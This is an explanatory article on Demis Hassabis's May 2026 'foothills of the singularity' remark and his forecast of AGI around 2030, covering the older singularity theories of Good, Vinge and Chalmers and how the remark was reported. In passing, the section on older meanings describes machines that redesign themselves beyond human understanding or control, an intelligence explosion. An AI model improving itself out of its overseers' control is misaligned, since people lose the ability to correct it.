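# Demis Hassabis's "foothills of the singularity" remarks and AGI forecast of May 2026

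## What did Hassabis say in May 2026, and where?

### Background

Demis Hassabis, a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and led it until August 2026. On 19 May 2026, he ended the opening presentation at Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference, by saying that people would look back on the present and see that they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". In its older sense, the singularity is the point at which machines start improving themselves beyond human understanding. Over the following week, Hassabis repeated and explained the remark in interviews and in a talk at Stanford University. He forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities, would arrive around 2030, give or take a year.

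Hassabis was a chess prodigy, made video games in the 1990s, and later wrote a neuroscience dissertation showing that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory, also lose the ability to imagine rich scenes. In the Stanford talk, published as a transcript by the university's business school (McDowell, 2026), he describes all of this as preparation for building AI, which had fascinated him since his teens. The business plan he took to investors in 2010 was "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else".

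DeepMind started with a couple of million dollars and first worked on the Atari game Pong. Its system received only the screen's pixels as input and went months without winning a point before it started winning games. A later system, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaFold then predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, compared with about 150,000 found through fifty years of laboratory work, and DeepMind released the predictions for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

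Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with another of its research arms, Google Brain, in 2023, as Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions* (2026) recounts. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models that most of Google's products now use. Hassabis also heads Isomorphic Labs, an offshoot that applies AI to drug discovery. It announced $2.1 billion in new funding the week before I/O. So Hassabis had a rare scientific record when he made the May forecast, but he also had a large commercial interest in AI.

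Some terms recur throughout Hassabis's remarks that week. A model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Gemini, OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude are large language models, which learned mainly from text, though current versions also handle images and sound. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and a frontier laboratory is one of the few companies able to build one. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reports Hassabis's example of an agent that books a week's holiday across 20 websites, where a chatbot would only answer questions about it. A harness is the software around a model that gives it the tools, memory and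 instructions for such work.

Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said his definition "has never changed", according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026): AGI is a system that can deploy all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Journalists tend to use a looser definition. Fast Company Middle East, for example, describes AGI as AI at least on par with human thinking "across an array of domains". A system could meet that description and still lack some human abilities, so a forecast based on one definition does not necessarily apply to the other.

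### The keynote, 19 May

The line came at the end of a long product launch. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) lists the announcements. Google unveiled its Gemini 3.5 models and Gemini Omni, which makes video from any mix of text, images, sound and video. It also introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs around the clock, along with a redesigned search box and smart glasses. In one demonstration, Google showed its coding product, Antigravity 2.0, building an operating system on its own for less than $1,000. Fortune (2026) noted the company's figure of 900 million monthly users for the Gemini app.

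In a recording played near the start of the event, Hassabis described AI as "the ultimate tool to solve all the world's most complex scientific problems". He began his own part of the presentation, at the end of the event, by saying that AGI was "just a few years away", as PCMag's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted more of his remarks, in which Hassabis said AGI was "on the horizon" and spoke of "immense promise, but also enormous responsibility".

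Just before the closing lines he introduced Gemini for Science, a set of experimental tools for researchers. Quartz (2026) lists three of them:

- Hypothesis Generation starts from a research problem that a scientist has defined. Several agents then propose, debate and rank possible explanations, in what Google's *Gemini for Science* calls an "idea tournament", and attach citations to their claims.
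- Computational Discovery writes thousands of variations of a piece of scientific code and scores them in parallel, for problems such as solar forecasting or epidemiology. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) puts the same work at months by hand.
- Literature Insights helps researchers find their way through published papers.

According to the news report *Google I/O 2026* (2026), Hassabis presented the suite as evidence of AI's potential and linked it to the hope of "one day solving all disease". The tools are much more relevant to whether AI can speed up research than to whether AGI is near, because a scientist still chooses the problem in the first tool, and the second needs some way to score its answers.

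*Demis Hassabis said this might be the 'foothills of the singularity.' What?* (Bonifield, 2026) quotes the end of his remarks word for word. Hassabis said that "Google's cutting-edge research and products" would help unlock AGI's potential for the whole world. "When we look back at this time, I think we will realize," he continued, "that we were standing in the foothills of the singularity." He then promised "a profound moment for humanity" and a "new golden age of scientific discovery and progress". He thanked the audience and told them to enjoy the rest of the conference.

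A shorter version soon circulated. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) quotes him as saying on stage, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". This is defensible as a paraphrase, because if this period turns out to have been the foothills, we are in them now. But it drops his "I think" and turns a prediction about how this period will be judged, at some unstated future point when the course of events is clear, into a flat statement about the present. Because foothills come before the mountain, neither version claims that the singularity has arrived.

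### The interviews and the Stanford talk

A few hours after the keynote, Hassabis made clear to Albergotti that its ending was deliberate. "We debated it back and forth," he said. He added that this year he had really felt "that it's the beginning", with agents becoming useful, AI coding starting to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics speeding up. He did not suggest that this amounted to AGI, which in his view "is going to have to understand the physical world". Albergotti sees Gemini Omni, which Google had presented on stage as a toy for altering home videos, as a step toward that understanding.

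The next day, 20 May, Axios co-founder Mike Allen interviewed Hassabis on stage at the conference. PCMag reports that Hassabis narrowed his AGI forecast from "just a few years away" to "around 2030, plus or minus a year". He expected it to arrive through gradual upgrades rather than as one abrupt event. When Allen asked how anyone would recognise AGI, Hassabis proposed training a system on physics up to 1901 and seeing whether it could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905, which he said today's systems clearly could not do.

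Much of the rest of that conversation was about the industry. Hassabis called the contest between the labs "the most ferocious competition that's ever been in tech history", and said he did not really agree with how some of his peers talk about AI. He complained mildly that Silicon Valley is obsessed with velocity, when direction matters more. According to the news report *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* (2026), one thing that had impressed him was making small video games with AI late at night, a job that would once have taken many months. "I think we can start feeling it now," he said of the singularity.

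He gave the same window for AGI to Harry McCracken of Fast Company in another interview that week, saying "2030 is when I expect it to arrive", plus or minus a year. He also used the foothills metaphor there, but more modestly. "There's a lot that we're sort of in the foothills of now," he said, referring to models that are both very capable and able to act as agents, and to the risks that come with them. He thought AI could accelerate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats within a year or a year and a half.

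On Friday 22 May, Hassabis spoke with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, at the university's Graduate School of Business. Levin asked what he had meant by the line, and remarked that Google's press team might not have been thrilled with it. Hassabis offered to give "the full thing I said", but in McDowell's transcript he adds an aside, "maybe I'm thinking 10 years from now", to the point about looking back. The keynote gave no date for this. The Stanford version puts it in about 2036, some six years after his central date for AGI, which makes the remark a little easier to check. The summary at the top of the Stanford page begins the sentence with "Ten years from now", which was not in the keynote on 19 May and is not exactly what he said on the 22nd.

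Hassabis repeated his forecast that AGI was "only a few years away", at 2030 plus or minus a year. (The machine-made transcript gives the year as "20, 30".) He was more urgent than before, telling Levin that society needed to hear this "because we don't have long to prepare for what that means". He also qualified his metaphor, saying that there was "a lot more work" still to do and that the present was just the beginning.

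The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reported that Hassabis called the change a "species-level transition" that leaves humanity "little margin for error" over the next decade. The transcript Stanford published doesn't include either phrase or several exchanges the newspaper describes, such as the one about booking a holiday, so it is probably abridged.

Axios published its own article on 26 May, which is easy to confuse with Allen's interview. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* describes Hassabis as "speaking with Axios after his appearance at Google I/O", which suggests a second conversation, offstage. The article's best-known lines are also all missing from PCMag's long account of his onstage interview with Allen. He told Axios that the coming year of agents was "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI, and admitted that some of his terms had been "a little bit provocative". He wanted governments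 and economists to take the matter more seriously.

The article also says that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but "now sees 2029 as a possibility". The newsletter version, published the same day, calls 2030 his "central estimate" (Axios, 2026). His forecast did not change that week, though these reports alone might suggest it did. The window he had given Allen six days earlier already included 2029, and he had told Levin the same thing in between.

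### The change of role in August

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and kept his role at Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the Gemini models as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The timing looked awkward because, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, Jumper had left for Anthropic, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving at the same time to start a company. But *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that nobody had pushed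 him out and that he had been handing over these duties for at least a year.

Google published the staff memos on its blog as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis told his colleagues that he had been working towards AGI all his life and that "like many of you, I feel it is close at hand". He was giving up the daily running of the laboratory to have "the time and space to focus on the big picture", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

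## What does he mean by the singularity?

Hassabis uses "the singularity" to mean the period around the time when machines become as intelligent as people. His meaning is milder than that of the people who made the term famous, who used it for what happens once machines are far more intelligent than people.

### The older meanings

The idea is older than its name. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people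 would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) traces the word to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but he seems to have meant ordinary technological progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create superhuman intelligence and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

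Vinge stressed the limits of prediction. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", because beings much more intelligent than us would be driving events. He thought science fiction writers had already met "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. Self-improving AI was one of several ways he thought we might reach this point. Computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. In every case, he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

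The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The first date is almost the same as Hassabis's date for AGI, but Kurzweil did not call the arrival of human-level AI the singularity.

Chalmers turned the idea into an explicit argument. In his terms, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

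1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning he assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban prevents it. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. The third step matters most, and he supports it with Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see even the first step within thirty years, and Hassabis's forecast falls within that period.

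Chalmers separated this argument from another about speed. Suppose that machines take two years to design successors that run twice as fast. The successors need one year for the next doubling, and later doublings take six months, then three, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, so in theory infinitely many generations fit into four years. Physics rules this out, but the calculation explains why a mathematical term for a point where quantities become infinite seemed suitable. Chalmers called this growth to infinity the strict sense of "singularity". The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. There is also a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences.

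### Hassabis's version

In January 2026, Hassabis told Bloomberg that "the singularity is another word for a full AGI arriving", as Bonifield reports, and that "we're nowhere near that". On the day of the keynote in May, he told Albergotti that the word, at least as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". He gave his fullest account three days later at Stanford. According to McDowell's transcript, he said that AGI is the technology and the singularity is the era "in and around when the advent of AGI happens". He expected it to be "a new human era".

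These statements don't quite fit together. Hassabis described the singularity as an event in January but as a period by May. Taken literally, his words to Albergotti also mean we are already in the singularity, whereas the foothills metaphor implies we haven't reached it. His Stanford answer is probably the best guide, because he was asked directly what he had meant. It also makes the change since January look smaller, because a person can be in a mountain's foothills and still be nowhere near the summit. Some of the change was real, though, since he told Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, that several things he had thought "a bit further out" were happening now.

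Hassabis's AGI belongs at or near step one of Chalmers's argument, perhaps slightly above it, because Hassabis wants a system that could match Einstein and Chalmers asks only for one that matches an average human. But Hassabis uses "singularity" for the stage before machines overtake everyone, while Good, Vinge and Chalmers were all concerned with what happens afterward.

His definition therefore doesn't require runaway self-improvement, which he treats as a separate and unsettled matter. He described the present to Axios as "soft self-improvement", his term for coding agents that make engineers more productive. At the World Economic Forum's January meeting in Davos, he said it was "an unknown" whether AI could improve itself with no human involved. According to the forum's transcript, he added that "you may need AGI itself" to do it in some domains, and that physical hardware might limit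 the speed. Good also put the very capable machine before the explosion, but he thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, while Hassabis leaves that open.

Hassabis also mostly drops Vinge's idea of a wall across the future that we cannot see past. He says that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory", and he complained at Stanford that some of his peers sound far too certain. But he thinks the future is uncertain mainly because people have yet to decide what to do about AI, whereas Vinge thought we could not foresee it because we could not follow the thinking of whatever was shaping it. Hassabis also forecasts what will come after AGI. He told the Stanford audience that if the technology goes right, people will be travelling to the stars and using the resources of the solar system in the next 10, 20 or 30 years.

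The two differ most over the place of humans. Vinge expected the human era to end, while Hassabis expects a new one to begin. In the keynote Hassabis called AGI "a force multiplier for human ingenuity", and he has long described AI as the ultimate tool for science. Vinge denied that an ultraintelligent machine could be a tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Hassabis used the phrase "golden age" in his closing lines. Vinge used it for a world where the singularity never happens, in which computers become very powerful but none ever wakes up, and progress stops.

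Hassabis does agree with Vinge on the cause, the scale and roughly the date. He expects machine intelligence to bring about a turning point in human history, and the central year of his forecast, 2030, is the last year in Vinge's predicted range.

Hassabis also differs from Vinge on how sudden the change will be. Vinge thought it would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Hassabis expects the series of gradual upgrades he described to Allen. This is compatible with Chalmers's argument, which allows decades between steps. But gradual progress makes Hassabis's forecast harder to check, because if abilities arrive one at a time, AGI arrives when the last missing one does, and people may disagree for years about whether that has happened.

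### Is it fair to call this the singularity?

Bonifield, writing for The Verge, objected that Hassabis's definition differs from the one familiar from Vinge and Kurzweil. The older texts support this. In Hassabis's defence, the word has never had a single agreed meaning, and his use is closest to a loose sense that Chalmers recorded in 2010. Hassabis has also explained what he means whenever an interviewer has asked.

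But the keynote audience heard the word without the explanation, and the stronger meaning was still the usual one in 2026. Introducing a World Economic Forum podcast of one of Hassabis's Davos sessions, Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the Forum, defined the singularity as the hypothetical point when AI systems can improve themselves "faster than humans can understand or control". In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined it as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution" and quoted Hassabis's line about the foothills as an example. A reader of that article would reasonably conclude that Hassabis had predicted an intelligence explosion, which he had not. Bonifield's objection to his choice of word is therefore a good one, though it has no bearing on whether AGI will arrive around 2030.

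### Why he chose the word

Hassabis has given two reasons for using the line. It survived an internal debate, and he told Albergotti that he "wanted to be authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI". At Stanford he said that several technologies and uses were coming together, and that their combined effect, rather than any single advance, had persuaded him strongly enough to say so in public.

The second reason is that he wanted to persuade people to start preparing for AGI. He admitted to Axios that this was partly why he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms. He particularly had economists in mind, including his friends in the field.

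The two reasons are compatible, since Hassabis could believe what he said and also phrase it for effect. Still, the second is a reason to take the wording less literally than the forecast. Minutes earlier, he had told the same audience that AGI was just a few years away. Since he defines the singularity by AGI's arrival, the closing line was more memorable but added little information. He also suggested at Stanford that "ulterior motives", such as raising money, might lie behind some of what the industry says about AI. One could ask whether such motives also influenced his own line, which closed a two-hour product launch.

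### How Altman and Musk use it

Other heads of AI companies had used the word before him, and more boldly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a six-word story in January 2025 that the singularity was near and that it was unclear which side of it we were on. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon (the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns) and that the takeoff had begun. Like Hassabis, Altman expects a fairly smooth change. But he is closer to Good, because he described researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research as an early form of recursive self-improvement.

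Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, went further in January 2026 and announced that we had entered the singularity. When Hassabis was asked about this in the Bloomberg interview later that month, he called it "very premature", according to an unsigned summary, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). His own remark in May was more cautious than Altman's or Musk's, but it brought him much closer to the kind of language he had rejected four months before.

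### Which parts can be tested?

The closing line depends on his forecast for AGI, which will be wrong if no system has all the cognitive abilities of the human brain by the end of 2031. This forecast is easier to test than the one he gave Bloomberg in January, a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030, because neither outcome can refute a single 50 percent forecast.

He also predicts that AGI will bring "a new human era". Economists could check part of this against output and employment figures if he said how large a change would count. Beyond that, historians would have to judge whether a new era had begun, and they tend to make such judgments long afterwards.

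The foothills claim is the hardest part to test, because he didn't say how long a period the foothills cover. If AGI arrived in 2045, people could still look back and call 2026 the foothills. They could also choose an earlier starting point, such as AlphaGo in 2016, which Hassabis told Levin was "maybe the start of the modern AI era", or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

He chose 2026 because of its progress in agents and AI coding, so the metaphor still commits him to the view that these are on the route to AGI. If agents stopped improving and researchers reached AGI some years later by a quite different method, his date might still be right, but 2026 would look more like a detour than the start of the route.

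## Was he reported accurately, and how was he received?

The reporters who covered the keynote mostly quoted Hassabis accurately. Other writers made more errors when they translated, shortened or summarized him, and several of these errors made him sound more dramatic or less precise than he had been. A student newspaper's account of the Stanford talk is the hardest to judge, because its most striking quotations are missing from the university's transcript.

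### The "species-level transition"

Those quotations are "species-level transition" and "little margin for error". The Stanford Daily also put the first in its headline. McDowell's transcript also lacks several others, including Hassabis's description of today's chatbots as "quite static" and his estimate that an AI tutor might get a student "80% there in terms of knowledge".

Speech recognition errors probably don't explain this. The business school warns that an automated system produced the transcript, which has some obvious mistakes, such as "SOL" for Seoul, where AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. But when these systems make errors, they usually get individual words wrong, and they rarely drop whole exchanges.

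Cuts to the transcript are a better explanation, and there was at least one. According to the newspaper, the school's dean, Sarah Soule, introduced Hassabis, but her introduction isn't in the transcript. Some of the missing quotations, however, belong to an exchange that is in the transcript. The newspaper reports that when Levin asked why DeepMind had given AlphaFold away, Hassabis answered, "We stood on the shoulders of giants." The transcript has Levin's question and a long reply, in which Hassabis makes a similar point in different words, about giving something back to the biologists whose data AlphaFold had learned from. If the newspaper's quotation is exact, someone removed it from the middle of that reply.

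Stanford also put the talk on YouTube. Recall's *A Conversation with Demis Hassabis, Co-Founder and CEO of Google DeepMind* (2026), a machine-made summary of the video, covers some introductory remarks missing from the transcript, then goes through the conversation topic by topic. It contains neither of the disputed phrases, but this is weak evidence because any summary leaves a lot out and this one also makes mistakes. Hassabis complained at Stanford that economists were not taking AI seriously enough, but the summary has him asking for attention from "not just technologists and economists", which almost reverses the complaint. It also describes the leading labs as "working together" on agents, when he had said only that all of them were working on the problem.

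The two phrases may be genuine, but neither the transcript nor the summary confirms them. The Stanford Daily kept both when it updated its article a little over an hour after publishing it. They fit the urgency of the rest of the talk, so he plausibly used them, but a paraphrase that a reporter working from notes had put in quotation marks would fit too. For now, anyone who repeats the phrases should credit them to the newspaper.

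A more important discrepancy is how soon he wanted people to act. The newspaper reported that he argued for more international coordination on regulation "within the next five to 10 years", but in the transcript he says the race between the labs has to change "urgently". Five to ten years from May 2026 would be 2031 to 2036, and he expects AGI by 2031 at the latest.

### The date of AGI

Hassabis's forecast was simple, but it still changed when it was reported. A hurried reader of Axios could conclude that he had moved his forecast for AGI to 2029, although his window of 2029 to 2031 had always included that year.

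Two Chinese reports widened Hassabis's forecast window to 2028–2032. In June, *诺奖得主斯坦福对谈全景还原*, from the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), gave the Stanford forecast as around 2030 with an error of "one or two years". In October, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), gave it as "three to five years" with an error of at most one year. Three to five years from the spring of 2026 is already about 2029 to 2031, so the additional year counts the same uncertainty twice.

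The Paper also placed the Stanford talk two months after an April interview, which would put it in June, but Hassabis spoke on 22 May. The mistake is understandable, because the business school didn't publish its transcript until 18 June and Recall's summary of the video is dated 5 June. The wrong date makes it look as if Hassabis had shortened his forecast yet again at Stanford, when he was repeating what he had told interviewers earlier that week. The same article called him DeepMind's chief executive, eleven weeks after he had given up the post.

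### Changes of meaning

Reports distorted the metaphor more than the date. Digital Today (2026), a Korean technology news outlet that relied on The Verge's report, changed "the foothills of the singularity" to the "start of a singularity", which moves the singularity from the future into the present. Yet the same article weakened his forecast. It suggested that Google was presenting a long-term vision "rather than an official declaration that AGI is imminent", and cited his January statement that AGI was nowhere near. But in the same keynote he had said that AGI was "just a few years away".

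*Google I/O 2026* reported Hassabis as saying that humanity was getting closer to the singularity, which it defined as the moment when AI "begins to improve itself and outpaces human intelligence". Hassabis means something else by the word, and readers could not have known that the definition was the reporter's.

The largest distortion was a headline that circulated widely in China, according to TMTPost. It attributed to Hassabis the view that people born after 2000 might be the last in history who need to look for a job. He says nothing like this in the transcript. He told the students that AI might change the nature of jobs, perhaps with more small ventures and fewer big companies, and then added, "I don't know."

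TMTPost published its article to correct such misreadings, but added an exaggeration. The article quotes a promise that anyone who combines AI with their own field will become a hundred times more creative and productive. In the transcript, the hundredfold figure refers to the size of the project expert programmers could take on. The article also bases much of its career advice on "capability overhang", the gap between what AI models can already do and what people use them for. Hassabis mentioned the term once, near the end of the talk.

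### First reactions

Telecom Live's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis’ remarks on AI at I/O* (2026), a short item on an Indian trade site, reported that the closing line drew "audible gasps" at the conference and remarked that the technology industry usually saves such phrases for podcasts and late-night posts on X. The setting probably surprised the audience more than the claim did, because Altman and Musk had already made stronger claims about the singularity.

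Bonifield's headline at The Verge ended with "What?", and Bonifield noted that the presentation had turned philosophical after "a couple of hours of apps and itineraries". Bonifield compared Hassabis with other executives who talk about AI in grand terms, such as Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who has called AI systems "cognitive amplifier tools", and Luma AI's Amit Jain, who claimed that AI was the key to saving Hollywood. Hassabis does resemble them, but he put a date on AGI the next day, so at least part of what he said can be proved wrong.

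Albergotti was more sympathetic in Semafor. He called the ending "poetic, if slightly abrupt", but thought it was a useful reminder that even small product features now indicate how far AI has come. He thought Google's long list of announcements made more sense as one technology appearing in many places. As an example from outside the keynote, Hassabis told him that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car division, was testing models that would give its cars a kind of "imagination" for dangerous or unpredictable situations. Every's *Notes From the Foothills of the Singularity* (2026) took a similar view of the conference, and said there was less to marvel at than the year before but that this might be the most important I/O yet.

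MIT Technology Review focused on what the keynote meant for science. According to a summary of its article posted on daily.dev, a site for programmers, Hassabis was signalling a move from specialized tools such as AlphaFold towards agents built on large language models that can do research themselves. One sign of the change was that Jumper, Hassabis's colleague on AlphaFold, had moved to AI coding. Another was that a general-purpose OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture.

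Much of Hassabis's scientific authority comes from AlphaFold, which more than three million researchers have used but which only predicts the structures of molecules. His success with specialized systems shows that he can choose important problems and solve them, but it is only indirect evidence that he can predict when AGI, which would have to be general, will arrive.

Some later coverage was openly mocking. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, wrote in October for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that somebody else's AGI had arrived the month before, so Hassabis's must be on "another timeline". The joke relies on his high bar for AGI, which the article explains: he regards high scores on fixed tests as narrow optimization and wants a system capable of original thought. The title is less fair, because it describes him as "taken off the shelf" by Google, although people familiar with his thinking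 had said in August that nobody pushed him out.

### The charge of hype, and his reply

Song (2026) made the sharpest criticism in *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?*, a column published in The Verge the day after the keynote. Song criticized Hassabis's hope of "one day solving all disease", which he had expressed shortly before the line about the singularity. Song argued that researchers in the audience would have understood Hassabis to mean that AI greatly shortens the time some discoveries take, while the average person probably heard that Gemini was going to cure everything.

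Song doesn't deny that the tools are useful. Researchers have used AlphaFold in developing malaria vaccines and in identifying a protein behind "bad" cholesterol. But promising discoveries still have to go through trials, and the tools have limits that a keynote leaves out. AlphaGenome, a Google model that helps researchers predict mutations in DNA, was not designed to make predictions about an individual person's genome. Song estimated that eradicating cancer and other unsolved diseases would take at least 20 years, probably more, and called even that aggressive. Song sees statements like Hassabis's as part of a culture of "sciencewashing", in which bold scientific language makes a claim look more solid than it is, but adds that Hassabis had not committed "a colossal crime". Later in the year, The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* made a similar complaint about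 the industry's leaders in general.

One can take the charge further than Song did. Because Hassabis gave Google's own products a part in unlocking AGI's potential, his closing words presented a list of products for sale as part of a turning point in history. *Google I/O 2026* pointed out that the company did not launch its biggest new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, at the event, so Google also had something to distract attention from. Isomorphic Labs had announced its new funding only a week before he spoke about solving all disease, and nobody will be able to hold Google to either promise at next year's conference.

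This gives Google a motive, but it doesn't show that Hassabis was insincere. He has described AGI as his goal since long before he had products to sell. He told the Stanford audience that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived perhaps ten years later. That would be a strange thing to say if he only wanted to promote Google's products.

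He answered the general charge at Stanford, when Levin asked about surveys showing that Americans have a very negative view of AI. Hassabis said that the public was right to be concerned, and he put some of the blame on his peers. In McDowell's transcript he calls them "way too certain" in some of their pronouncements and suggests that the public may be detecting "ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things". He named nobody. (The transcript also has him saying that these peers are "being very careful with their communication", which makes little sense next to the complaint. The software probably missed a "not".)

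His remedy was for the industry to produce results. He said there should be "20 AlphaFolds" and that people in AI should "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer". This is roughly Song's criticism, and it also applies to Hassabis, who three days earlier had talked in the hypothetical about curing every disease. In October, The Paper reported that Isomorphic planned to start its first human trial by the end of the year.

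The complaint about certainty also partly applies to Hassabis. "Everything is going to change in the next 10 years," he told the students, adding that this was the only thing he could tell them for sure. His position is consistent, because he is confident that the change will be enormous and unsure whether people will handle it well. But the economists he complains about doubt that the change will be so large, so he can't treat its size as settled.

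## How has his AGI forecast moved?

Hassabis sometimes names a year for AGI and sometimes says only how many years away it is. The second kind of forecast is easy to misread because the dates it implies depend on when he made it. "Five to ten years" means 2030 to 2035 if said in January 2025, but 2031 to 2036 if said in January 2026, so someone who repeats it after a year has moved their forecast a year later. Someone who says "four years" and then, twelve months later, "three years" hasn't changed their forecast.

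Hassabis's forecasts vary more than he suggests when the number of years he gives until AGI is converted into calendar dates. Most centre on 2030, but in early 2026 he twice gave ranges that began in 2031, and in October 2026 he brought the date forward to 2028 or 2029. The Paper called the October forecast his most urgent so far, though it falls within a range he had given in January 2025.

### From 2010 to 2025

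The oldest forecast dates from DeepMind's founding. In April 2026, Hassabis told the podcast 20VC that his co-founder Shane Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive. The founders extrapolated the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. According to *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a transcript of the episode, they predicted AGI would take "around 20 years", which gives 2030, and Hassabis thought this was "pretty much on track".

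This account relies on his memory and flatters him, though he pointed out that the posts are still online for people to check. He was less confident during the months when DeepMind's first system kept losing at Pong. In McDowell's transcript, he recalls wondering then whether the founders were 10 or even 20 years too early.

In May 2023 Hassabis gave a much vaguer forecast, telling a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). That allows any date up to 2033.

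Hassabis was more definite in January 2025, when he told the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably three to five years away". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz (2025) found him "refreshingly measured" and reported that he expected no laboratory to reach AGI that year.

In 2025, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50 percent, according to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. She interviewed him in Paris that year alongside Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and recalls his estimate in the World Economic Forum's transcript of their next meeting.

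That June, he said AGI would let people colonize the galaxy "beginning in 2030", according to *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025). This makes sense only if AGI arrives by 2030. By the time of the Stanford talk, he was allowing 10, 20 or 30 years for travel to the stars, so he had become more cautious about space travel but not about AGI.

### From January to May 2026

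In January 2026 Hassabis gave two AGI forecasts that are hard to reconcile. He told Kantrowitz in another interview that AGI was five to ten years away, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* quotes him as saying that one of the obstacles, getting AI to learn continuously, "has not been cracked yet". But when Minton Beddoes asked him at Davos the same month whether he stood by his 50 percent estimate, he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline".

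If AGI has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030, half of the probability falls within the next five years, and a range of five to ten years leaves that half out. He may have meant "five to ten" as a round figure. He may also have been stressing the slower possibilities to an interviewer who wanted to know what was still missing.

The range he gave in February was also late. He told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years", as Business Today (2026) quoted him. The same article said this meant AGI could arrive by the end of the decade, but five years from February 2026 is February 2031. A second Business Today item, published later that month, had AGI "potentially arriving within five years", which made five years the upper limit instead of the lower one. He probably gave the longer range, since Outlook Business' *AI is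 a Huge Opportunity for India's Youth* also gives five to eight years.

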